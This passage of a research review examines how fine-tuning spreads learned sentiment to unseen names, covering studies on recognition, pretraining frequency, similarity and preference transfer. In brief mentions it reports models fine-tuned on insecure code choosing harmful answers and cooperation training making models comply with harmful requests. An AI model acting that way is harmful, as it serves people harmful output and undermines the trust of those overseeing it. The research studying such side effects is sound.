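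Place names contain clues too, though. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-analyses Gurnee and Tegmark's results and finds that spelling alone accounts for half to two-thirds of the probes' scores for world and US places. The probes also recovered 63% to 77% of what spelling left unexplained, so the models encoded information beyond spelling. Still, a model can partly infer from a name's spelling that it belongs to a town, without having learned anything about the town.

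The six unseen cities in the 2023 study fit this surprisingly well. At the strictest pairing of cities with criticism, sentiment fell for Parkville, Johnstown and Pearl City, whose names contain "ville", "town" and "city". It rose for Brooklyn, New Braunfels and Fort Madison, whose names contain no word for a town. If chance decided which three fell, this exact split would have a 1 in 20 probability, and some pattern is easy to find in six names after the fact. But pretraining coverage alone doesn't easily explain the split, because Brooklyn is by far the most famous of the six and its sentiment should have fallen first.

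### What a fine-tuned model does with unfamiliar questions

If a model doesn't recognise a name, it still has to write something. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, investigated how fine-tuning influences a model's answers to questions outside its knowledge. They propose that fine-tuning teaches a model a blind guess. When the base model knows something relevant to a training example, fine-tuning can build on it. When it doesn't, the model can still reduce its error by learning which answers are common among such examples:

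$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} L\big(P(y), s_i\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the desired answer to example $i$, and $L$ is the training error. The question doesn't appear in $P(y)$, so the guess is the same for every unfamiliar question. In ordinary fine-tuning, the guess is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar training examples.

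Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, which asks for short answers. They measured how unfamiliar each question was to the base model, using the probability it gave to the correct answer for MMLU and the number of wrong answers among 12 samples for TriviaQA. They then changed the desired answers to the unfamiliar training questions and examined how the model answered new questions.

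| Test | Unfamiliar training examples | Answers to unfamiliar new questions approached |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D | An even spread over A, B, C and D |
| MMLU | Half B, half C | Half B, half C |
| TriviaQA | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
| TriviaQA | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

The models mostly answered familiar questions correctly. In the second MMLU run, the answers to the familiar training examples were still spread over all four letters, so the drift toward B and C must have come from the unfamiliar ones. In another TriviaQA run, Kang and colleagues used the same number of "I don't know" answers, but for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. That model's answers didn't vary with familiarity.

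Other training methods produced the same drift. In one reinforcement learning run, a correct answer earned 2 points, and a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. A random guess among four options then averages $\frac{1}{4}(2) + \frac{3}{4}(-3) = -1.75$ points, which is better than the −3 for abstaining, and the model increasingly guessed as questions became less familiar. When abstaining carried no penalty, it increasingly abstained instead. Kang and colleagues also trained models to judge whether an answer was correct. These models tended to rate unfamiliar answers as correct if all the unfamiliar answers in training were correct, and as wrong if all were wrong.

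### The same blind guess for cities

Sentiment toward unseen cities might follow the same rule. If the restaurant reviews contain four favourable sentences for every unfavourable one, 80% of the corpus is favourable at every value of $p$. A model that doesn't recognise Parkville and falls back on the corpus average should then write equally favourable text about it at every $p$. The scores for unseen cities varied little, as this predicts, but they rose slightly with $p$ in all three models.

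Under Kang and colleagues' rule, however, the blind guess is the average over only the unfamiliar training examples, which may not have the same mix of names as the whole corpus. The table shows what share of the sentences with unfamiliar names is favourable under three invented assumptions about how many names the base model fails to recognise.

| Unfamiliar cities | Unfamiliar companies | Favourable share at $p = 0.2$ | Favourable share at $p = 0.8$ |
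|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.68 | 0.88 |

This complicates the simplest version of the coverage explanation. If cities are the less familiar category, most unfamiliar names in the training text are cities, and the model can learn that unfamiliar names tend to be criticised. Sentiment toward unseen cities would then fall as $p$ rises, just as it would if the model had recognised them. Results from Chan and colleagues suggest that familiarity can serve as such a cue. In OLMo-2's pretraining text, larger countries tend to appear more often (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model can often pick the larger of two countries by picking the more frequent one.

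A rising line requires more unfamiliar companies than unfamiliar cities. That could be true, because the Forbes list includes companies such as Yuexiu Property and Suzano Papel e Celulose, which English-language web text presumably rarely mentions. But it is nearly the opposite of what Susaiyah and colleagues suggest.

The comparison with Kang and colleagues also has limits. A trivia question has one right answer, which the model either knows or doesn't, whereas any name can appear in a favourable sentence. The models also learned the sentiment of individual seen cities, however obscure, in 30 passes through the corpus, so a blind guess may have been less necessary.

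### A city that the model partly takes for a company

The blind guess assumes that a model either recognises a name or doesn't. Recognition could instead be partial. The following model comes from none of these studies, but it helps to show what partial recognition would do. Suppose the fine-tuned model treats an unseen city as a city with weight $w$ and as a company with weight $1-w$. The expected favourable share of its text is then

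$$S(p) = w\,F_{\text{cities}}(p) + (1-w)\,F_{\text{companies}}(p)$$

where the two $F$ terms are the favourable shares of the training sentences about each category. With four favourable sentences for every unfavourable one:

| $p$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
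| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with $p$ | -0.93 | 0 | +0.72 |

(The correlations use eleven evenly spaced values of $p$.)

If the model fully recognises the city, moving $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the favourable share from 0.94 to 0.50. At $w = 0.5$, the share is 0.72 at both values of $p$. At $w = 0.3$, it rises from 0.63 to 0.81. So we would expect a positive correlation for unseen cities if the models treated those names more like companies than like cities.

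The correlations that Susaiyah and colleagues report for unseen cities imply a $w$ of about 0.34 for GPT-2, 0.30 for GPT-Neo and 0.39 for OPT. At those weights, the favourable share would vary about half as much as it does for a fully recognised city, which fits their remark that the unseen cities varied least. The same calculation gives unseen companies a weight of 0.75 to 0.89 *as companies*. At $p = 1$, GPT-2 should therefore write less favourably about unseen cities than about unseen companies, as it did for the twelve test names.

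These weights are rough because they assume a ratio of four to one and that sentiment follows the favourable share exactly. The second assumption can't be quite right, because the correlation for OPT's seen companies was 0.99 and the highest these assumptions allow is 0.93. Small random changes could also have produced a positive correlation in scores that barely moved.

The blind guess is a special case in which $w$ changes with $p$. If $w$ equals the share of training sentences that name cities, $S$ stays at 0.80 throughout. If $w$ is fixed at 0.5, $S$ peaks in the middle of the range, where the text is most favourable.

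One possible reason a model would take an unfamiliar town for a company is that the company list is more varied. It includes surnames (Jacobs), initials (VF), foreign places (Bank of Ningbo) and even Oshkosh, a manufacturer named after a city in Wisconsin. An odd name may therefore seem more like the companies than the American towns. This is a guess, and without separate evidence about $w$, the weighting model describes the result without explaining it.

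### Surprising words spread further

The recognition hypothesis implies that sentiment spreads less readily when the model knows less about a name. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, because the text the model least expected spread furthest in their experiments.

They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, write 1,320 short texts around 12 keywords, with three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The texts ranged from plain facts to scrambled words. One claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. Sun and colleagues trained a model on one text at a time by putting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. They then checked how much more probable the keyword had become after unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted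 water is". Their score for this spread, which they call priming, is an average ratio:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over openings of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{opening})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{opening})}$$

If a keyword's probability after one opening rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that opening contributes a ratio of 100. After the text about joy, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water.

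Of eight measurements taken before training, the probability of the keyword in its own text best predicted priming. The keyword spread to other contexts when this probability was below about one in a thousand, but hardly spread otherwise. The relationship held in three model families (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama), and in PaLM 2 it appeared after only three exposures spaced 20 training steps apart.

Sun and colleagues also raised the keyword's probability directly, by rewriting the 48 texts that had caused the most priming so that they introduced the surprising idea in smaller steps. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and PaLM 2 still learned the original statement. In a separate test, discarding the largest 8% of weight changes during training cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%.

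They don't know why surprise has this effect. A surprising text may require a larger change to memorise, for example from a probability of 0.00001 to nearly 1, and some of that change may affect the model's other outputs. Memorising and priming increased together during training in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

### Coverage of the trained name and of the tested name

These findings don't conflict, because Sun and colleagues measured how unexpected the trained keyword was, while the recognition hypothesis concerns how well the model knows the tested name. Surprising sentences about Altoona could change a model a great deal without affecting its sentiment toward Parkville, because nothing connects Parkville to Altoona.

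A name can also be surprising in context even when pretraining covered it well. "Canada", one of Sun and colleagues' keywords, appears countless times in every model's training data, but it is improbable in a text that leads up to another country. In a restaurant review, the chance of any city or company name appearing in place of a dish is probably well below the threshold of one in a thousand. Sun and colleagues' finding therefore predicts that both kinds of name should start appearing everywhere after fine-tuning, and they did. But this finding concerns the spread of the trained names themselves, and the puzzle about Parkville is whether sentiment spreads to a different name.

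Low coverage can also make trained items harder to learn. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports on models further trained on documents with updated facts. How often an entity had appeared in pretraining was the strongest predictor of whether the models learned the update. They learned little about rare entities and never learned some at all. Sentiment in the city and company study doesn't seem to show the same difficulty, since sentiment toward seen cities followed $p$ closely. Parikh found that preference optimisation can even favour less obvious brand names.

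The evidence on tested items is more mixed. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to give the code numbers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. The model gave the right code for 5.8% of terms absent from the fine-tuning data. Nearly all of these successes came from the 40 terms, out of 378, for which the base model already had some hidden knowledge of the code. The model was also more likely to give the right code if that code occurred more often in the biomedical literature. But code numbers are arbitrary, so knowing what kind of term a code belongs to doesn't help. The experiment therefore tests whether fine-tuning brings out knowledge the model already had, not whether the model extends something newly learned to other members of a category.

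*Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026) tested whether a model could tell when a verb was metaphorical, and found no such effect of frequency for verbs held out of the fine-tuning data. For verbs in the fine-tuning data, accuracy rose with general frequency (a rank correlation of 0.42). A model can apparently apply what it has learned to rare held-out verbs as well as to common ones, perhaps because the rest of the sentence provides context, which a prompt consisting only of "Parkville" lacks.

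Mehri and Schütze (2026) ran the closest modern test of the recognition hypothesis in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took a relation the base model had already learned, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the model on statements about many places, such as that the emblem of Italy in an imaginary novel shows a crab, without mentioning continents. Then they asked it about the emblems of held-out places, such as Munich. The model can answer correctly only if it groups Munich with the other European places, much as GPT-2 would have to group Parkville with the other cities.

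Mehri and Schütze repeated this for 70 relations, six of which concerned a set of 300 towns, in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could predict a name's original category from the model's internal activity, testing the probe on names it hadn't been trained on. The better the probe did on a relation, the better the new labels extended to names held out of fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model.

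Pretraining frequency explained little of this. Mehri and Schütze counted how often the names occur in Dolma, a public pretraining corpus, and the correlations were still 0.85 to 0.91 after controlling for those counts. The base model's ability to give the right answer when prompted was not enough either. It correlated with success at 0.63 to 0.74, but at only 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the probe. So a model can complete "Munich is located in" correctly and still fail to use the fact when it learns something new.

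Mehri and Schütze also compared several explanations for the wrong labels that models gave to held-out names, splitting the credit equally when more than one explanation predicted the same wrong label. By this count, the probe's top three categories accounted for 21.5% of all errors, compared with 8.8% after the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. So the fine-tuned models' wrong labels matched errors already present in the base model's internal activity more often than chance would explain. A model that gave an unseen city the sentiment it had learned for companies would be making the same type of error.

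This supports recognition as a condition for passing on a category's label, but it weakens the link between recognition and coverage. It doesn't rule out a link, because the frequency control uses an average for each relation and so doesn't compare Brooklyn with Parkville. All 11 models are also at least 16 times the size of GPT-2's smallest version, and may recognise small towns that GPT-2 doesn't. The label was also an animal name in an imaginary novel rather than a sentiment, so the result may not apply to sentiment.

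Rarity might also affect sentiment directly, rather than through categories. In BERT, Wolfe and Caliskan found that rarer non-white names had less pleasant associations, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation did not appear with a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and in GPT-2 both correlations were close to zero. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that chatbots associated the chief executives of Google and OpenAI with more positive words than the less famous head of Anthropic, but three people are too few to establish a link with fame. In any case, subtracting the base model's score would remove a constant bias against rare names.

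### Estimating what the base model knew

Nobody has yet measured pretraining coverage for the names in the city and company study. The most direct of several ways to do so is to count how often each name occurs in the pretraining corpus. According to *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), a search tool called infini-gram can count the occurrences of an exact string in a public corpus in about thirty milliseconds. One of its indexes covers the Pile, GPT-Neo's actual pretraining corpus. GPT-2's corpus isn't public, but Wolfe and Caliskan used an open imitation of it.

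Such a count is a minimum, because the search misses any occurrence with a different spelling or a line break inside the name. A count of zero may only mean that the query failed. Searches are also case-sensitive, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) notes, so "Fort madison" and "Fort Madison" need separate counts. Both would be useful here, because the prompts used the first form and most pretraining text presumably used the second. For "Hope", the count would be large but almost meaningless, because the word has many other uses. *LMEnt* avoids this problem by counting mentions of an entity instead of a string, but it covers only its own corpus, which GPT-2 was not trained on.

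Substitutes for counting work badly for exactly the names that matter most. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted 2,000 entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens behind OLMo 3. They compared the counts with Wikipedia page views and with the models' own judgments of popularity. For locations and the 32-billion-parameter model, the rank correlations with the counts were:

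| | All 400 locations | The 200 rarest |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.83 | -0.02 |
| Model's score for each location | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Model's choice between pairs | 0.86 | 0.24 |

The first column overstates how well these measures track coverage, because the 400 locations are the 200 most common and the 200 rarest from a sample of 5,000, and almost any measure can separate those two groups. Among rare places, page views do not track coverage, and the model's judgments track it only weakly.

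Another substitute is the probability that the base model gives to the name itself, which is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. It is easy to compute for any open model, but it depends on how the tokeniser splits the name. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compared strings that had just made it into a tokeniser's list of pieces with strings that had just missed. Having its own piece made a string up to 17 times as probable in small models, and about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million parameters. Comparisons are therefore safest between names with the same number of pieces, though a name like "Hope" will still get a high probability because it is also a common word.

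The recognition hypothesis only requires the model to classify a town's name as a town. Ferrando and colleagues tested models by asking for specific facts, which is stricter than necessary here and too hard for a 125-million-parameter model to do reliably. A simpler test is to give the base model an opening such as "Parkville is a" and compare the probability of "city" or "town" with that of "company" or "bank". This would give a separate estimate of $w$ for every name before any fine-tuning. If partial recognition explains the results for the unseen cities, the names with the lowest estimates should be the ones whose sentiment rose with $p$.

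## Which new entities count as similar

A model that recognises Parkville as a town can also group it by its size, its country or the "ville" at the end of its name. If the towns criticised in fine-tuning are all small, American and named this way, the model could extend the criticism to towns, small places, American places or names ending in "ville". Each of these groups includes a different set of unseen names.

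Mehri and Schütze grouped their pool of 300 towns in six ways: by region, by the country's official language, and by bands of latitude, longitude, elevation and population. Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, is in the lowest population band (150 to 39,653), presumably with small towns from all over the world. In each experimental run, the training labels matched one grouping exactly, which rarely happens in ordinary text.

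Suppose someone trains a model to praise a few cheap American cheeses and criticise some expensive foreign ones. These examples are consistent with a preference for those particular cheeses, for cheap things or for American things. The model's opinion of a cheap foreign car would help show which of the last two preferences it had learned, but the training data contains no cars.

### Why the examples can't decide

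The calculation with shared and individual parts extends easily to several properties. Suppose the model represents each item as a sum of unrelated parts, one for each property the item has, plus a part of its own. The first step of training then changes sentiment toward an unseen item by

$$\Delta = \eta \sum_k |f_k|^2 D_k$$

where the sum runs over the properties that the unseen item has, $f_k$ is the part that represents property $k$, and $D_k$ is the number of favourable training sentences about items with that property minus the number of unfavourable ones.

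Suppose the fine-tuning data contains 50 sentences praising cheap American cheeses and 50 criticising expensive foreign ones. $D_k$ is 0 for "cheese", because praise and criticism cancel, and +50 for both "cheap" and "American". The data therefore doesn't favour either of these two properties, and whether the sentiment extends more to cheap things or to American things depends on $|f_k|^2$, which is how strongly the base model represents each property.

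Mixing the properties in the training data removes the ambiguity. Suppose the praised cheeses are all American and the criticised ones all foreign, but half of each group is cheap. Then $D_k$ is still +50 for "American" but 0 for "cheap". The table gives the changes in units of $50\eta$. It assumes that the model represents "American" with three times the weight of "cheap", and leaves out any separate parts for "foreign" and "expensive".

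| Unseen item | Cheap and American always together | Price and origin mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, American | 4 | 3 |
| Expensive, American | 3 | 3 |
| Cheap, foreign | 1 | 0 |
| Expensive, foreign | 0 | 0 |

Consistent with this, Mehri and Schütze found that new labels extended best along properties that a linear probe could read from the base model. In their smallest model, they also replaced the animal names with 13 other kinds of word, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. The kind of label therefore seems to matter little, though none of the labels was a sentiment. Unlike the cheese example, their experiments did not test two equally good groupings against each other.

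In the city and company study by Susaiyah and colleagues, all the cities came from an American database while the companies came from around the world, so a model could have learned to disparage American names in general. In that case, sentiment should have risen less for American companies than for foreign ones. Instead, it rose by an average of 0.22 for the four unseen American companies and 0.12 for the two foreign ones, Air France-KLM and Korea Gas. Two foreign companies are too few to settle whether the model learned to disparage American names, but the results give no sign that it did.

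### Earlier text and the luck of pretraining

In the cheese experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on one of two sets of documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. They then gave all the copies identical training on those preferences. When offered choices among unseen items in art, transport, fashion and politics, the models chose in line with the explanation in their earlier documents. Because the cheese examples were identical, they can't have determined which way the preferences extended to new items.

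Comparing the two models doesn't show how a preference spreads when nothing explains it. It also can't separate the documents' effect on how the model interprets the cheeses from their direct effect on its choices. Documents favorable to American things might move a model toward American cars even without any training on cheeses.

An experiment with invented names shows more clearly how text creates a grouping. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) made up eight entities and arranged them in a tree, with pairs inside groups of four. The entities on each branch shared two invented properties. The researchers then continued pretraining two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Sentences about the invented entities made up about 2–4% of the text used in this stage.

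Sobotka and colleagues also gave one entity a property that its partner in the tree never had in the training text. For example, a model might train on "bisder chubbles bragely" and then have to continue a sentence about "ruper", bisder's partner. When continuing sentences about the partner, the models gave this property a higher probability than properties of entities elsewhere in the tree. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties. The names were random, so the models could only have learned which entities were alike from their shared properties.

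The researchers also rearranged the same eight names into a new tree and trained the models further. The old grouping gradually faded, but these models learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the old one. If the same is true of real names, it would be somewhat hard to use fine-tuning to make a model treat two things as alike when pretraining had put them in different groups.

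The prompt can also change which entities a model treats as similar. In models with about a billion parameters, a few example sentences in the prompt that implied a different grouping overrode the one learned in training. A name like "Parkville" might therefore take on different sentiment in a list of towns than in a list of firms.

With the same added text, larger models extended properties less, both in Pythia (from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and in OLMo 2 (from one to seven billion). Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact so quickly that they need the shared structure less, and larger Pythia models did memorise faster. Susaiyah and colleagues had expected larger models to do better, but the new result fits the lack of spread between brands in *VISTA* more easily. That comparison is loose, because the new result comes from eight invented entities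 rather than real brands such as Boeing and Starbucks. More pretraining before the new text generally strengthened the extension.

Models pretrained on the same text can still group entities differently. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 copies of a small model on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as codes, and the copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned every copy to work out the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. The four cities in each training question were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

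The copies' final pretraining errors were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Changing the random order of the fine-tuning data usually affected accuracy much less. The cause seems to be each copy's internal map of the cities. When Yang and Park trained two poor copies to imitate the internal activity of a good one, their accuracy rose to 0.27 and 0.28. Training them to imitate the good copy's outputs instead left accuracy at about 0.07. So two base models can write almost the same text about a set of cities and still differ in what they extend from one city to another.

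In another version, the pretraining text never mentioned a city in the Americas together with one from elsewhere. None of the fine-tuned models could answer the mixed questions reliably, and supplying the missing relations during fine-tuning didn't help in any of 25 runs. This is a geometry task in a very small model, so it is only indirect evidence about sentiment. But it is consistent with the finding from work on invented names that fine-tuning mostly uses existing similarities.

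The direction of an effect can also depend on when in pretraining a model was saved. According to *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints of a model more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

Luck in pretraining is unlikely to explain the 2023 results for unseen cities, though, because all three models showed the same pattern.

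### A liking for Latin

An experiment in *Story Imprinting* (2026) demonstrates that a preference can spread without any text to explain it. The researchers generated short stories in which one person helps another with either Latin or botany. The helper gives good advice on both subjects and never states a preference. In one set, the narration implies through posture, pace and gesture that the helper enjoys Latin and dislikes botany, and in another it implies the reverse. Two other language models checked every story, and the researchers discarded any in which the narration named the preference.

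They fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, on 4,000 stories from one set or the other. They then asked it which of two tasks it would prefer, presenting 400 pairs in both orders. The original model chose Latin over botany 36% of the time. The table shows the results after fine-tuning, including for three pairs of subjects that the stories didn't cover.

| Choice | Helper likes Latin | Helper dislikes Latin | Gap |
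|---|---|---|---|
| Latin over botany | 81% | 22% | 59 points |
| Ancient Greek over zoology | 84% | 28% | 56 points |
| Cryptography over mycology | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Linguistics over geology | 77% | 62% | 15 points |

The effect does weaken with distance in meaning. Almost all of it reached Greek and zoology, but only about a third reached cryptography and mycology, and a quarter reached linguistics and geology. With three pairs, the pattern is rough. The researchers judged the distances themselves, and many people would put linguistics closer to Latin than cryptography is. (One of the cryptography tasks did involve a Caesar cipher, which may have helped.)

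The model trained on a liking for Latin may have chosen Greek over zoology because it had come to favour Greek, to avoid zoology, or both. Comparing each subject with something neutral would have separated these possibilities.

The gradual weakening suggests that a model's inferences depend on more than whether two things belong to the same category. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tested the effects of category and similarity separately. It used pairs of concepts that were similar or dissimilar, and related by category or unrelated, and asked models whether a property of one also held for the other. Both category and similarity affected the answers. Whether a model extends a learned sentiment to Pearl City may therefore depend not only on Pearl City being a city, but also on how closely it resembles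 the cities in the training text.

A second pair of subjects in *Story Imprinting* produced a less regular result. Here the helper liked spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support, or the reverse, and a third set of stories implied no preference:

| Choice | Neutral stories | Helper likes spreadsheets | Helper dislikes spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets over emotional support | 43% | 66% | 16% |
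| Logic puzzles over comforting books and films | 36% | 61% | 32% |

On the trained subjects, the two sets of stories moved the model by similar amounts in opposite directions (+23 and -27 points). On the unseen subjects, one set moved it 25 points and the other only 4. This resembles the puzzling result for cities and companies, where swapping the two categories gave nearly mirror-image results for seen names but not for unseen ones.

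Each set of stories contains both liking and dislike, so the explanation can't simply be that dislike spreads less readily. Perhaps the model associates spreadsheets with logic more strongly when the stories present them as something to enjoy. But this is one comparison, and random variation between runs may account for part of the result. On two other pairs of unseen subjects, the gaps between the models were 13 and 17 points, again much smaller than the 50-point gap on the trained subjects.

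The effect on Latin was weaker with GPT-4.1, which chose Latin over botany 43% of the time after the stories that favoured Latin, 30% after neutral stories and 15% after stories with the reverse preference. The three conditions ranked in the same order for all three unseen pairs.

These experiments measure the assistant's stated preferences rather than its sentiment toward entities, because they use the question "Which of the following would you prefer to do?" A model could choose translating Cicero over identifying a fern and still write as warmly about ferns as before. The stories even give it a pattern for doing so, since the helper advises equally well on both subjects. Parikh's finding that models name Nike but recommend Brooks also shows that the answer depends on the question. The Latin experiment is good evidence that a preference can spread by similarity, but not that the model would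 write unfavourably about botany, let alone zoology.

### Similarities that are hard to guess

People may not be able to list the relevant properties in advance. Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* used stories in which a helper makes an odd comparison to otters or octopuses when the other person is confused. Small details, such as a branded cup, link the helper to either an elite university, such as MIT, or a less prestigious one, such as Middle Tennessee State. Helpers linked to elite universities mention one animal and the rest mention the other, and the researchers also trained models with the animals swapped. They filled in the university names last, so the two kinds of helper otherwise came from the same stories.

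When a user of the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 said they were confused, the assistant mentioned the elite helpers' animal 49.6% of the time and the other helpers' animal 21.7%. The model seems to treat the assistant as more like someone from MIT, although this isn't stated in the stories. Resemblance in manner had a similar effect in tests on Kimi-K2.6, where the assistant picked up a habit from polite, helpful characters about half the time and from dismissive ones about a tenth of the time.

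If a university's name on a cup can affect which habits a model adopts, then a detail such as a company's industry or a town's region could affect which names share a learned sentiment. The comparison is loose, because the similarity in the cup example is between a character and the assistant, not between two named things that a text describes.

Parikh's brand results show which brands the models prefer, but not what property those brands share. The models pick specialist brands such as Brooks, but also a discount supermarket (Aldi) and a luxury house (Hermès). A preference for low prices would explain Aldi but not Hermès. Parikh calls the common quality "taste" and concedes that it is only partly describable. It also seems to be widely shared, because models from many developers converge on the same picks.

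### Predicting what will follow

If people can't list the relevant similarities, they may be able to read them from the model. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this for values instead of names. They took 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or avoiding a preachy tone, from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one at a time, using both preference optimisation and ordinary fine-tuning. They then used 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict to measure how each model's adherence to all 66 had changed.

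Their score for the effect of training on value $v_1$ on another value $v_2$ is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the base model's adherence to $v_2$, from 0 to 1, and $a'$ is its adherence after training on $v_1$. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the remaining distance to 1, so it scores +0.5. A fall from 0.4 to 0.3 scores -0.25.

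Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tried to predict these scores from several measures of how similar two values are. One measure compared the values' written descriptions, using a separate model that turns text into vectors. Others used the base model's internal activity. For one of these, they calculated the average difference in activity between answers that followed a value and answers that went against it. Two values count as similar if these differences point in the same direction.

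Similarity based on the written descriptions barely predicted $G$, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best measures based on internal activity reached 0.45, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Some of what remains is beyond any measure of this type. Similarity is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues put the highest possible correlation for a two-way measure at about 0.89. They calculated this by comparing the scores with a version averaged over both directions, which already contains the original scores. If the two directions vary equally, a correlation of $r$ between them gives a ceiling of

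$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r}{2}}$$

so a ceiling of 0.89 corresponds to an $r$ of only about 0.58. Even two completely unrelated directions would give a ceiling of 0.71. Spread between values is therefore a good deal less symmetrical than the figure of 0.89 suggests.

Hunter and colleagues found even less symmetry when fine-tuning on traits such as spitefulness and cooperation. The effect of trait A on trait B had a correlation of only 0.18 with the effect of B on A. If the same is true of names, training on criticism of Boeing could change a model's sentiment toward Airbus more than the reverse, so both directions would need testing.

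In their experiments, training on one trait moved the others, on average, about a quarter as much as it moved the trained trait. Some of these changes were unwelcome and hard to foresee. For instance, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

Results for traits and values are a limited guide to sentiment about names, because training on one trait can directly train another. For example, the same answer can be both cooperative and compliant. A sentence about Altoona doesn't also describe Pearl City, so any effect on Pearl City has to come through what the two names share inside the model. A quarter is therefore not a reasonable default for sentiment, and *VISTA* found no spread between brands.

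The methods of prediction may carry over better than the numbers. For ordinary fine-tuning, Hunter and colleagues compared several ways to forecast which traits would change:

| Basis for the forecast | Correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
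| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |

Running the same training on another model predicted which entities a model would treat as similar much better than reasoning about which ones should be. Its success suggests that separately pretrained models share many of these similarities, despite the large differences between Yang and Park's small models. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues found the same for values. The similarities between values measured in one model correlated with those in another at 0.84 on average.

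Instructing a model takes far less compute than fine-tuning it. To guess which other names a model would write about more negatively after fine-tuning on criticism of Altoona and Clifton, a researcher could tell the base model's chat version to dislike those two places, then see how it writes about Pearl City, Brooklyn and the Danube.

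## What a test must measure to tell the explanations apart

To check a forecast of which names a model will describe differently after fine-tuning, a researcher needs a measurement that separates dislike of Pearl City from a generally negative tone. The measurements in the 2023 city and company study can't fully do this because of how they score text and because they cover few names.

### What the scorer rates

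Susaiyah and colleagues scored their models' output with TextBlob. TextBlob looks up each word's sentiment in a word list and averages the results, as *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) describes. Suppose a model continues the prompt "Parkville" with "was a relief after an awful week in Brooklyn". The sentence is positive about Parkville and negative about Brooklyn, but its one strong opinion word is "awful". A word-list scorer would rate the whole sentence negative, and the study would count it as criticism of Parkville.

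Susaiyah and colleagues acknowledge that TextBlob scores sentences "without considering local polarity dynamics". In their sample output, for example, OPT continued "awful stuff" by calling some smoked China Life Insurance "outstanding". The name can also affect the score, because TextBlob's word list rates "new" as mildly positive. "New Braunfels" may therefore score slightly higher if the scored text includes the prompt.

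Averaging many texts cancels most random scoring errors, but not errors that depend on writing style, because fine-tuning changes the style. A model that has learned to write effusively about side dishes will score higher after "Pearl City" even if the effusiveness is unrelated to the city. TextBlob scores can't be used to distinguish that general change of tone from a liking for the city.

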